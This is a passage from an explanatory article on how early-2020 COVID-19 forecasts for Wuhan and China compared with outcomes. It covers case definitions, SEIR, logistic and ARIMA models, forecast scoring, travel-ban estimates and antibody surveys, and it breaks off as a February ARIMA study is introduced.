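# How early-2020 forecasts of COVID-19 cases compared with what happened

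## What was being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

COVID-19 is the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, the capital of China's Hubei province. The Chinese government closed off the city on 23 January 2020, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and by 10 April countries had reported more than 1.5 million cases and nearly 93,000 deaths. During those months researchers published many forecasts of how many cases a city, a country or the world would have and when the numbers would peak. Governments used such forecasts to plan hospital beds and lockdowns.

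Some of the forecasts came close and others missed badly. Comparing the numbers isn't enough to tell which, because "cases" has several meanings and many of the published numbers were projections for conditions that never occurred.

### Infections, cases and peaks

An infection is a person who has caught the virus, whether or not they were tested. A confirmed case is an infection that the authorities counted under the case definition in use that day. The ascertainment rate is the share of infections that become confirmed cases. Cumulative cases are all confirmed cases so far. Daily new cases, also called incidence, are the cases confirmed on one day. Active cases are confirmed cases who have neither recovered nor died.

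An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Over seven weeks, 3,000 people in a town catch the virus. The health authority confirms one in four of these infections, each a week after it happens, and each confirmed case stays active for three weeks, including the week of confirmation.

| Week | New infections | New confirmed cases | Cumulative cases | Active cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
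| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| 4 | 800 | 250 | 375 | 375 |
| 5 | 480 | 200 | 575 | 550 |
| 6 | 160 | 120 | 695 | 570 |
| 7 | 60 | 40 | 735 | 360 |
| 8 | 0 | 15 | 750 | 175 |

New infections peak in week 3, new confirmed cases in week 4 and active cases in week 6, while cumulative cases never fall. A forecast of a peak in week 3 and a total of 3,000 would have been exactly right about infections, but its total would look four times too high against the official count.

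China's ascertainment rate, unlike the town's, changed greatly within weeks. Zhang, Vynnycky and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, estimated that the authorities detected 3.5% of infections before 19 January 2020 and 36.6% afterwards. At those rates, daily confirmed cases would have risen about tenfold even if the number of new infections per day had stayed constant.

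Part of the reason was the case definition, which the National Health Commission issued in seven versions between 15 January and 3 March. Under version 1, a patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence of the virus. Version 5, in February, let doctors in Hubei count patients based on symptoms and chest imaging alone. The daily count jumped to 15,152 on 12 February, when the province began to include these patients.

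Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated that successive changes to China's case definition raised the share of infections detected by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2, or roughly eightyfold in total. They estimated that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (95% credible interval 161,000 to 359,000), rather than 55,508, if version 5 of the definition had applied from the start and there had been enough tests. They also warned that anyone who ignored the changes would overestimate how fast the epidemic was growing, because some of the rise in the count came from the broader definition.

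### Models of transmission

Many early forecasts came from an SEIR model, a set of equations that moves people between four groups: susceptible (S), exposed, meaning infected but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and removed, meaning recovered or dead (R). Feng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of the COVID-19 epidemic trends based on SEIR and AI models*, write the basic version, for a population of N people, as follows:

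dS/dt = −βSI/N  
dE/dt = βSI/N − σE  
dI/dt = σE − γI  
dR/dt = γI

An infectious person would infect β others a day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of the population is susceptible, so the I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections a day, and the newly infected move from S to E. Exposed people become infectious at rate σ, after 1/σ days on average. Infectious people recover or die at rate γ, after 1/γ days on average.

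At the start, S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially. Growth slows when people catch the virus, which shrinks S, or when they meet fewer others, which lowers β. Most control measures work by lowering β. A forecast that keeps β constant therefore assumes nobody's behaviour will change, whether or not this is stated.

The equations describe infections, but the data modellers had were confirmed cases. Feng and colleagues treated the infectious group as the confirmed cases. Early in the epidemic, this was a drastic simplification. Zhang and colleagues estimated that undetected infections, if as contagious as confirmed ones, accounted for about 98% of transmission at that stage.

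The letter R also stands for the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. Its starting value in a fully susceptible population is R₀, which in the basic model equals β/γ (β infections a day for 1/γ days). Its value at a later time t is Rₜ. An epidemic grows when Rₜ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. If a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, then Rₜ = R₀ × s, which falls to 1 when s = 1/R₀. Growth therefore stops once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, give the standard values of this share as 50% for an R₀ of 2 and 67% for an R₀ of 3.

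The same arithmetic applies to control measures. Zhang and colleagues put R₀ in China at 2.33, so measures that prevented more than 1 − 1/2.33, or 57%, of transmission would have been enough to make the epidemic shrink, even with almost everyone still susceptible. They estimated that the actual measures cut the reproduction number to 0.04.

An uncontrolled epidemic continues past the threshold, because the people who are infectious at that moment go on infecting others. In the simple model, the share P of the population that eventually catches the virus solves P = 1 − e^(−R₀P), which gives about 80% for an R₀ of 2. Some early projections were very large because their equations included no control measures, so most of the population caught the virus.

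The immunity threshold is less fixed than the formula suggests. R₀ depends on how people live as well as on the virus, and early estimates for different countries ranged from 2.0 to 6.5, according to Vegvari and colleagues. They also cite a simple model in which differences in age and social contact lower the threshold to 43%.

### Models that extend a curve

Other forecasters extrapolated from past case counts without modelling transmission. A common choice was the logistic curve, C(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where C is cumulative cases, K the final total, r the early growth rate and t₀ the day on which new cases peak. The forecaster finds the values of K, r and t₀ that best fit the counts so far, then extends the curve to predict later counts. ARIMA models also work from the case series alone, predicting future values from past values and errors.

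Models that fit a curve to past counts need no assumptions about incubation or contact, which helps when little is known about a disease. According to *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, compartmental models such as SEIR often assume that everyone in a population mixes at random, and their users often fix parameters in advance, which can make the results look more certain than they are. But a fitted curve has no term for a lockdown, so extending it assumes that controls will stay as they were when the data were collected, whether strict or absent. According to *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, which fitted logistic curves to regional counts up to May 2020, the method works only within a single wave, with fairly constant testing and no serious disruption.

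### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a scenario projection is a statement of what would happen under stated conditions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, but add that the boundary is not sharp. Forecasts also rest on assumptions, for instance about public behaviour. According to Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, forecasters include their uncertainty about those assumptions in a single probability distribution, while projection modellers treat some of the assumptions as conditions and usually give no probability that they will hold.

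Usage of "projection" and "scenario" varies. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the modeller Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserves "projection" for an extrapolation under unchanged conditions and "scenario" for one in which conditions change. Both are conditional statements, and "scenario projection" covers both.

Suppose a team calculates that a city will have 100,000 cases by the end of the month with no control measures and 10,000 with a lockdown. The city locks down and records 12,000. If an evaluator scores the larger figure as a forecast, it is 733% too high, but that error doesn't measure the model's quality because nobody observed the city without a lockdown. The evaluator can fairly score the smaller figure as 17% too low, because the city did lock down. If the team had also given the lockdown an 80% probability, it could have combined the two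 figures into an unconditional forecast with a mean of 28,000, the kind of conversion Runge and colleagues describe.

In scoring real projections, Howerton and colleagues separated errors caused by assumed conditions that did not match reality from errors the model would have made even if they had. They kept the scenarios closest to what happened and dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant. They also caution that a projection can land near the outcome even when its assumed conditions were far from reality, and that such a match is not evidence that the model was good.

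A projection that assumed no control measures can still be partly tested, even though measures were introduced. Zhang and colleagues estimated that China's measures took about two weeks to affect transmission, so the projection's first days can be compared with what happened. Its inputs, such as R₀, can be checked against later estimates. If an author presented the no-control figure as what was going to happen, the absence of control was part of the forecast, and the whole error counts against it.

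### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a country has 50,000 cumulative cases, 2,000 of them from the past week. A model forecasts 3,000 new cases over the next week, with a 95% prediction interval of 2,000 to 4,000. The forecast's horizon, the time between making it and the date it is about, is one week. A naive baseline, a trivial forecast that a useful model should beat, is that the coming week will repeat the last one, with 2,000 new cases. The authorities then confirm 1,500 new cases.

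| | Cumulative cases | New cases in the week |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53,000 | 3,000 |
| Naive baseline | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Outcome | 51,500 | 1,500 |
| Model's absolute percentage error | 2.9% | 100% |
| Baseline's absolute percentage error | 1.0% | 33% |

The absolute percentage error is the size of the miss divided by the outcome. The model missed by 1,500 cases on either measure, but the cumulative outcome includes 50,000 already known cases. A forecast of twice as many new cases as occurred therefore has a cumulative error of under 3%, and the larger the existing total, the smaller that percentage. Comparing the model with the baseline is less misleading, because the model's error is three times the baseline's in both columns.

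Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, graded forecasts of deaths and intensive-care occupancy by mean percentage error: up to 10% was excellent, up to 20% good, up to 30% acceptable and anything higher poor. On a cumulative case count, this scale would rate the model in the table excellent. Percentage errors are also larger for overestimates than for underestimates by the same factor. A forecast ten times too high has an error of 900%, while one ten times too low has an error of 90%.

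The outcome also fell outside the model's prediction interval. One miss is weak evidence of a bad model, because a 95% interval should miss one time in twenty. Evaluators therefore look at coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. If only 60 of 100 95% intervals contained the outcome, the forecasters were far too confident. Forecasters could raise their coverage just by widening their intervals, so later evaluations also used the weighted interval score, which penalises width.

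All of this assumes that the forecaster had not seen the outcome. Any model with enough adjustable parameters can follow past data closely, so the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that the gaps between a model and the data used to fit it don't reliably show how large its true forecast errors will be.

Feng and colleagues reported that their models were effective in predicting the peaks and sizes of the epidemic. For Wuhan, however, they fitted the SEIR model to data from 23 January to 3 March 2020 and predicted cumulative infections for the following seven days, when transmission had already collapsed. China's cumulative case count rose by 0.7% in nearly three weeks, from 80,653 on 6 March to 81,218 on 25 March, so a forecast of no further cases would have done almost as well.

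Fitting to cumulative counts also makes estimates look more certain than they are, as King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues showed in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015). They simulated 500 epidemics with a known R₀ at each of three levels of measurement noise, then estimated R₀ from each epidemic twice, once from new cases and once from running totals. The average estimates were fairly accurate either way, but the 99% confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Each day's total includes all earlier errors, so successive points are not independent, and the resulting smooth curve looks like precise data. King and colleagues concluded that modellers should never fit to accumulated counts. The practice was common in work on Ebola. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared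 published estimates of R₀ for that epidemic and found that the intervals were about 85% narrower where modellers had used cumulative counts.

### The records that served as outcomes

Most comparisons check forecasts against counts from one of three kinds of record. National health authorities published their own counts; China's National Health Commission began daily reports on 20 January 2020. WHO collected confirmed cases from governments. A team at Johns Hopkins University in the United States ran a public dashboard of cases, deaths and recoveries. Gardner dates the dashboard to 22 January 2020 in *Tracking COVID-19 in Real-time*. It drew on a single Chinese website at first and on more than 3,500 locations by July 2020, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*.

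These records differ slightly even without mistakes. According to *Lessons Learned from CDC's Global COVID-19 Early Warning and Response Surveillance System*, WHO's data for a given day stopped at 5 a.m. US Eastern Time, while Johns Hopkins closed its day in the evening. Those hours matter in a fast-growing epidemic, but the date assigned to each case matters more. WHO dates cases by report, and Tsang and colleagues estimated that in China a report came an average of 8.6 days after the first symptoms, so a peak by symptom date comes more than a week before the same peak by report date.

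All three kinds of record changed after publication. WHO corrects earlier counts as new information arrives, and warns in its notes on the case data that bulk corrections can produce spikes or even negative values. Johns Hopkins moved some backlogs to the correct dates and left others on the dates they were reported. Daily new cases calculated by subtracting one day's cumulative total from the next include these corrections. For Middlesex County in Massachusetts, *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* found three days with negative new cases in the Johns Hopkins series. One of them, 3 September 2020, coincided with a state decision to stop counting probable cases identified only by antibody tests.

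Some forecasts have no usable outcome to be scored against. Gerlee and colleagues set out to score Swedish forecasts of total case incidence for 2020 but could not, because Sweden's testing strategy had varied too much during the year for case counts to be a reliable benchmark.

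## January 2020: projections for Wuhan and other Chinese cities

By 22 January 2020 the Chinese authorities had confirmed 444 cases in Hubei, but nobody knew how many people had been infected. Health officials in Bangkok and Tokyo were looking for sick travellers from Wuhan, and the number they found depended on how common the infection was in Wuhan. In the last week of January, two teams used cases among travellers to estimate how many people in Wuhan had caught the virus, then used their models to project future infections.

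### A model fitted to reported cases

Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2020) published the earlier projection in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV* on 24 January, the day after the government locked down Wuhan. They gave each major Chinese city its own SEIR equations and linked the cities using airline bookings from January 2017. The simulation began on 1 January, when officials closed the market they suspected was the source. The team assumed that from then on people caught the virus only from other people and became infectious four days later. They based the four days on SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus that spread in 2003.

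The team still had to estimate the transmission rate, the length of the infectious period, the number of people in Wuhan who already had the virus on 1 January, and Wuhan's ascertainment rate. They used a computer to search for the values that best reproduced the cases reported in China and abroad up to 21 January. In the best match, 24 people in Wuhan were infected at the start, and each infectious person infected 1.07 others a day for 3.6 days, which gives an R₀ of about 3.8. The ascertainment rate was 5.1%.

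This last figure depends on the team's assumption that authorities outside Wuhan found every infection. To account for the cases they found, Wuhan's epidemic had to be about twenty times larger than its confirmed cases suggested. If those authorities missed infections, it was larger still. Leaving out trains and roads raised the estimate, because if people travel only by air, more of them must be infected in Wuhan to explain the same number of cases elsewhere.

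On these estimates, 11,341 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 21 January. For 4 February, the team projected 191,529 infections, with a prediction interval of 132,751 to 273,649. They stressed that this scenario assumed no control measures, no change in transmission and normal travel. Wuhan's lockdown had begun the day before the projection was published.

On 27 January Read and colleagues issued a second version, with one more day of data and better statistics. The first version had used only the detected cases in Wuhan to predict infections among international travellers, and the second used all infections.

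| | Version of 24 January | Version of 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ (95% confidence interval) | 3.8 (3.6 to 4.0) | 3.11 (2.39 to 4.13) |
| People infected per day by one person | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| Infectious period | 3.6 days | 1.61 days |
| Ascertainment rate in Wuhan | 5.1% (4.8 to 5.5) | 5.0% (3.6 to 7.4) |
| Total infections in Wuhan | 11,341 by 21 January | 21,022 by 22 January |
| Projection without controls | 191,529 infections by 4 February | 105,077 people currently infected on 29 January |

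The new R₀ lay outside the old confidence interval, and the new interval was more than four times as wide, so the first version had greatly understated the uncertainty. The estimates of the transmission rate and the infectious period each changed by about a factor of two, in opposite directions, so the data did little to constrain either one alone. The revision also shortened the forecast horizon to a week and included a warning that the projection would be "a gross overestimate" if transmission had already fallen.

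The preprint's title ended in "epidemic predictions", which became "epidemic size estimates" when Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021) published the work in a journal as *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*. In the article, they compare the model with confirmed cases for 23 to 29 January, which they had not used to fit it. The model's predictions were too low for Hubei and other Chinese cities, and reasonable for cases exported abroad. Read and colleagues suggest that transmission may have risen, but also that the authorities may have been finding cases faster. Their model assumed a constant ascertainment rate, although China was repeatedly broadening its case definition.

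### Working back from infected travellers

Wu, Leung and Leung (2020), in *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread*, avoided that problem by basing their estimate on infected people who had travelled out of mainland China instead of on Wuhan's case counts. About 3,633 passengers a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people in the city and its surroundings. If infected people travelled as often as everyone else, each had about a 1 in 5,230 chance of flying abroad on a given day. One infected traveller a day therefore implied about 5,230 infected people in the area the airport served.

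The team ran an SEIR model of Greater Wuhan because there were too few infected travellers, and the epidemic was growing too fast, to estimate its size by multiplying their number by 5,230. The model assumed an incubation period of 6 days and an average of 8.4 days between the start of one person's symptoms and the start of symptoms in the person they infected. For any value of R₀, it gives the number of infected people each day, and dividing that by 5,230 gives the expected number of infected travellers. The team then looked for the values of R₀ that best fitted the number of travellers whose symptoms began between 25 December and 19 January. They stopped at 19 January, a week before they wrote, because confirming a case usually took up to seven days.

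The estimated R₀ was 2.68, with a doubling time of 6.4 days and 75,815 infections in Greater Wuhan by 25 January (95% credible interval 37,304 to 130,330). China's official count for the whole country at the end of that day was 1,975 confirmed cases.

The estimate depended heavily on how many people were assumed to have caught the virus from animals. Wu and colleagues assumed 86 such infections in December, twice the number of confirmed cases linked to the market. Raising the figure of 86 by 50% lowered the estimated number of infections by 38%, and doubling it lowered the estimate by 56%. With more initial infections, slower growth is enough to explain the same number of infected travellers.

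To project the epidemic's spread, the team linked more than 300 Chinese cities using location data from the internet company Tencent on travel by train, road and air. They estimated that Chongqing had already imported 461 infections from Wuhan, Beijing 113, Guangzhou 111, Shanghai 98 and Shenzhen 80. They then modelled three scenarios, in which transmission in every city from 23 January was unchanged, 25% lower or 50% lower.

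| Cut in transmission | Projected course |
|---|---|
| 0% | Wuhan peaks around April, other cities 1 to 2 weeks later |
| 25% | The peak comes about a month later and is about half as high |
| 50% | Reproduction number about 1.3; slow growth and no peak before July |
| More than 63% | The epidemic fades out |

The last row is the threshold 1 − 1/R₀, which the authors calculated but did not simulate. Their simulations stopped at a 50% reduction in transmission because studies of influenza suggested that measures such as masks and distancing could do no better. China's measures did much better. Kucharski, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Early dynamics of transmission and control of COVID-19*, estimated that the reproduction number in Wuhan fell from 2.35 on 16 January to 1.05 on 31 January. Their model missed the slowdown in cases in early February, so they thought the real fall might have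 been larger. *Early epidemiological assessment of the transmission potential and virulence of coronavirus disease* estimated that the number was 3.49 before 23 January and 0.84 afterwards, a cut of 76%.

None of the three simulated courses happened. Without controls, Wuhan's epidemic was projected to peak in April, but according to *Occurrence of COVID-19 Symptoms During SARS-CoV-2 Infection Defines Waning of Humoral Immunity*, the city of 11.2 million recorded seven new cases in April and May together. The 63% threshold held up, since transmission fell by more than that on the larger estimate and the epidemic faded out. The scenarios were poorly chosen, because a reader who took them as the range of likely futures would have expected the epidemic to last at least until summer. Teams that forecast in February, including Yang's and Zhan's with their migration models, had the advantage of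 data from after the closure.

Wu and colleagues were right that the virus had already spread beyond Wuhan. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* counted 262 Chinese cities that reported cases within 28 days, 59 of which reported their first case on 23 January. But Wu's team also judged that epidemics in the largest cities were probably growing exponentially, one to two weeks behind Wuhan. If cases in Beijing were growing in late January, the growth did not last. Feng and colleagues reported 21 new cases there on 2 February and 10 on 26 February.

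### The size of the hidden epidemic

Many other teams estimated how many people in Wuhan had caught the virus by the time of the closure, and their estimates varied widely. *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* used a model that separated documented from undocumented infections. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, fitted a global model of flights and ground travel to cases found abroad. *Estimating the prevalence and risk of COVID-19 among international travelers and evacuees* extrapolated to the whole city from travellers and from foreigners evacuated by their governments.

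| Estimate | Infections in Wuhan | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *Substantial undocumented infection* | 18,829 (3,761 to 38,808) | 10 to 23 January |
| Read and colleagues, second version | 21,022 (11,090 to 33,490) | 1 to 22 January |
| Wu and colleagues | 75,815 (37,304 to 130,330) | up to 25 January |
| Chinazzi and colleagues | 117,584 (62,468 to 199,581) | up to 22 January |
| *Estimating the prevalence and risk* | more than 140,000 | at the closure |

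The dates differ by a few days and Wu's figure covers a larger area, but that explains little of the sevenfold gap. The models also assumed different growth rates, with the number of infected people doubling about every 2.4 days in Read's second version, every 4.2 days in Chinazzi and colleagues' model and every 6.4 days in Wu and colleagues'. Reported cases had roughly doubled every two days in January, partly because the authorities were getting better at finding them. Kucharski and colleagues warned that fitting a model only to such counts would make estimates of the reproduction number implausibly high.

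The counts could also make forecasts too low. *Forecasting the long-term trend of COVID-19 epidemic using a dynamic model* describes one such forecast for Wuhan, made on 27 January. Because testing was so limited, the city's daily reported cases had been declining during the first week, and the model extended that decline.

Antibody surveys later provided a check that could detect infections never confirmed during the outbreak, because antibodies stay in the blood for months. *The prevalence of antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 among blood donors in China* found antibodies in 1 of 2,164 Wuhan donors from 15 to 22 January, in 169 of 5,587 (3.02%) during the lockdown, and in 225 of 10,043 (2.24%) from 8 to 30 April. *Occurrence of COVID-19 Symptoms* found them in 3.93% of outpatients at one Wuhan hospital between April and October.

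Other surveys found higher and lower rates. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies of patients in the local affected area*, found IgG, the longer-lasting type of antibody, in 7.51% of outpatients. Their test had a specificity of 98%, so about 2% of people who had never had the virus would test positive anyway. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Seroprevalence and asymptomatic carrier status of SARS-CoV-2 in Wuhan City*, found antibodies in 1.68% of 63,107 healthy people, but some of those people were from other parts of China, where the virus was much rarer.

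Applying the range of 2.24% to 3.93% to Wuhan's 11.2 million residents gives between 250,000 and 440,000 infections over the whole epidemic. Wuhan had 49,871 confirmed cases by 6 March, so the authorities eventually confirmed between one infection in nine and one in five. The calculation is rough because blood donors are healthier than average, hospital outpatients are less healthy, and antibodies fade.

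The surveys don't show which January estimate was right. Read's estimated 21,022 infections in Wuhan on 22 January would have grown to about 270,000 by the end of the month if they doubled every 2.4 days. Chinazzi's estimated 117,584 would have reached the same total in five days if they doubled every 4.2 days.

### The projection for 4 February

Read and colleagues' figure of 191,529 infections for early February became the best-known failure among the January projections. Feng and colleagues, for example, wrote that it "clearly overestimated" the outbreak, though their paper uses confirmed cases throughout, not infections. The figure looks far too high next to the 49,871 cases that Wuhan had confirmed by March.

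Read and colleagues projected 191,529 infections in Wuhan by 4 February 2020 and estimated that only 5.1% of infections became confirmed cases. Together, these figures imply about 9,800 confirmed cases, with a prediction interval of roughly 6,800 to 14,000. Hubei's health commission reported a cumulative total of 8,351 confirmed cases in Wuhan at the end of that day, which was within the interval. The converted projection was 17% too high. Comparing projected infections directly with confirmed cases gives an error of about 2,200%, nearly all of it because they are different quantities.

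The confusion is understandable, because Feng and colleagues' SEIR model counted only confirmed cases as infectious. The phrase "gross overestimate" came from Read and colleagues themselves, who warned in their 27 January version that their projection of infections would be one if transmission had fallen.

Antibody surveys suggest that the forecast of 191,529 infections in Wuhan by 4 February was not much too high, if at all. The share of the city's blood donors with antibodies reached its weekly high of 5.21% between 9 and 15 February and then stopped rising, though only 5 of 96 donors tested positive that week. Antibodies take a week or more to appear, so a plateau from mid-February implies that most infections had happened by early February. If the whole epidemic came to between 250,000 and 440,000 infections, the forecast is plausible and may be low. Kucharski and colleagues estimated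 that 5.2% of the city, about 580,000 people, had already caught the virus by 31 January. Their model missed the slowdown, so that number is probably too high.

The 17% error doesn't show that the projection succeeded, because it depends on 5.1% of infections being detected on 4 February, when the detection rate was rising. Zhang, Vynnycky and colleagues estimated that China detected 36.6% of infections after 19 January, and at that rate the same projection would imply 70,000 confirmed cases. Kucharski and colleagues thought there were at least ten times as many cases as reported in early February, which would imply at most 19,000. The projection also assumed that nothing would slow transmission, but Kucharski and colleagues estimated that growth had almost stopped by 31 January. If 191,529 infections was nevertheless about right, the most likely explanation is that too low a starting point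 offset growth that was too fast and went on for too long.

### Travel limits and the rest of the lockdown

In the first version of their paper, Read and colleagues also modelled the effect of closing Wuhan. They simulated cutting air traffic to and from the city by 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% from 23 January. By 4 February, these cuts reduced simulated infections elsewhere in China by 12.6%, 20.1%, 22.6%, 23.9% and 24.9% respectively, so each 1% cut in travel prevented about 0.25% of those infections. Even a complete stop would have prevented only a quarter of them, because in the model the other three quarters traced back to people who had left before the closure. The team concluded that travel restrictions were unlikely to halt transmission across China.

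They removed this analysis three days later because they thought a stochastic model, which includes chance, suited the question better. Without chance, a model treats every infected arrival as adding to a growing outbreak, although most arrivals cause no outbreak. Kucharski and colleagues estimated that a single infected arrival had a 17% to 25% chance of causing a large outbreak, and that the chance passed 50% only with four or more. Stopping later arrivals could therefore spare a city an outbreak, but big cities had already received too many. *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19* estimated that infected arrivals had peaked before the closure at 95 a day in Chongqing and 37 a day in Beijing. In cities of under 7 million people, where arrivals began later, the closure may have delayed or prevented them.

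Read and colleagues' analysis also covered only a small share of travel out of Wuhan. The bookings it used amount to about 21,600 air passengers a day, while Wu and colleagues estimated that 502,013 people a day left for other mainland cities by all means of transport before the holiday season.

Chinazzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model that included random variation and ground travel. With transmission unchanged, they found that the travel ban made no noticeable difference in Wuhan. Elsewhere in mainland China, it delayed the epidemic by about three days and reduced infections by close to 10% by 31 January, with local reductions ranging from 1% to 58%. Wu and colleagues had modelled an indefinite halt to all travel to and from Wuhan, and the effect was too small to see on their graphs.

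Two studies found larger effects. *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020; a different group from Zhang, Vynnycky and colleagues), used the close correlation between arrivals from Wuhan and confirmed cases in other cities to estimate that there would have been 118% more cases in the following week without the ban. Feng and colleagues replaced the 2020 migration figures in their model with those from 2019, when people travelled freely, and got about 1.5 times as many cases in most provinces within four weeks. The table puts all four estimates on one scale.

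| Estimate | Size without the travel limits, relative to size with them | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
| Chinazzi and colleagues | 1.1 times | 8 days |
| Read and colleagues, 99% less air travel | 1.3 times | 12 days |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5 times | 4 weeks |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 2.2 times | 1 week |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team assumed about spread inside the other cities. Read's and Chinazzi's models assume it continues unchecked, so locally acquired infections soon outnumber imported ones and a travel ban delays the epidemic by only a few days. Where local measures reduce transmission, as they soon did in most of China, imported cases make up more of the total and stopping them matters more. The two larger estimates also concern confirmed cases, and travellers from Wuhan were among the people most likely to be tested.

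Even the largest of these effects is far too small to explain why China's epidemic ended. When the travel ban began on 23 January, Wuhan also stopped its buses, metro and ferries and banned gatherings. Over the following days it set up quarantine and isolation, and other cities introduced their own restrictions. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate by Lai and colleagues that without any of these measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by 29 February.

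Because so many measures started almost together, case counts alone can't show how much each contributed. Estimating that requires models that change one thing at a time. Chinazzi and colleagues modeled limits on travel to and from mainland China. Without any cuts to travel or transmission, the mainland epidemic peaked in late April or early May in their model. Cutting travel by 90% delayed the epidemic by no more than two weeks if transmission was unchanged. Cutting transmission by 25% as well moved the peak to late June. Combining the travel limits with a 50% cut in transmission kept daily new infections below 1 per 1,000 people.

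## February 2020: ARIMA and growth-curve forecasts for China

By the second week of February 2020, China had published about three weeks of daily case counts, so forecasters could extend the counts directly, without the estimates of travel, incubation and hidden infections that the January models had needed. Two teams did so with data ending on 9 and 10 February, one with an ARIMA model and the other with growth curves. On 12 February, Hubei changed what it counted as a confirmed case, and the official total jumped far above both teams' forecasts.

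### How an ARIMA model works

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The forecaster chooses three whole numbers, called the model's orders and written (p,d,q), where p is the number of past values to use, d is the number of times to difference the series, and q is the number of past errors to use.

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the day before. Differencing cumulative cases once gives daily new cases, and differencing twice gives the daily change in new cases. Forecasters do this to get a stationary series, one whose average and spread don't drift over time, because the model uses a fixed relationship between each day's value and earlier ones. They then add the predicted changes back up, which is the "integrated" part of ARIMA.

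With p = 1 and q = 1, the differenced series w follows

w(t) = c + φw(t − 1) + e(t) + θe(t − 1)

Here c is a constant and e(t) is the error on day t, the part of that day's value that the model did not predict. The autoregressive term, φw(t − 1), carries over part of the previous day's value. The moving-average term, θe(t − 1), adjusts for the previous day's error. Higher orders add terms for earlier days, each with its own coefficient.

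To choose d, forecasters difference the series until it passes a stationarity test such as the augmented Dickey–Fuller test. If the swings grow as the values rise, they often take logarithms first. To choose p and q, they look at how strongly the series correlates with its own past. The partial autocorrelations, which remove the influence of the days in between, drop to about zero after lag p in a purely autoregressive series, while the ordinary autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag q in a purely moving-average series. For mixed series, forecasters usually compare several candidates with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients.

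Suppose a country has 1,000, 1,100, 1,220 and 1,354 cumulative cases on four successive days, and a forecaster has fitted an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with c = 60, φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.4. The forecaster first assumes that the error on day 2 is zero.

| Day | Cumulative cases | New cases | Predicted new cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | 100 | | 0 |
| 3 | 1,220 | 120 | 60 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 110 | 10 |
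| 4 | 1,354 | 134 | 60 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.4 × 10 = 124 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,485 (forecast) | | 60 + 0.5 × 134 + 0.4 × 10 = 131 | |
| 6 | 1,610.5 (forecast) | | 60 + 0.5 × 131 + 0.4 × 0 = 125.5 | |

The forecast for day 6 uses the predicted 131 new cases in place of a real count and sets the unknown error on day 5 to zero.

The prediction interval is calculated from the size of past errors. If these are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, 95% of them lie within 19.6 of zero, so the interval for day 5 is 1,485 ± 19.6, or about 1,465 to 1,505. The error on day 5 counts 1.9 times in the day 6 total, once through day 5's new cases and 0.5 + 0.4 times through day 6's. Day 6 also has its own error, so the combined standard deviation is 10 × √(1.9² + 1²) = 21.5. The interval for day 6 is therefore about 1,568 to 1,653, more than twice as wide as the interval for day 5.

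These intervals assume that the model is right and that future errors will resemble past ones. They leave out the uncertainty in the coefficients, which is large when the series is short. Like a fitted curve, the model also has no term for control measures. If this forecast is extended, new cases settle at 120 a day and the cumulative total keeps rising at that rate indefinitely.

### A two-day forecast from 22 values

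Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset*, applied this method to 22 daily totals from the Johns Hopkins dashboard. The totals ran from 20 January to 10 February and apparently covered the whole world. They forecast cumulative and new cases for the next two days. They called the cumulative series "prevalence", which in epidemiology means the number of people who have a disease at a given time, but the series also included everyone who had recovered or died.

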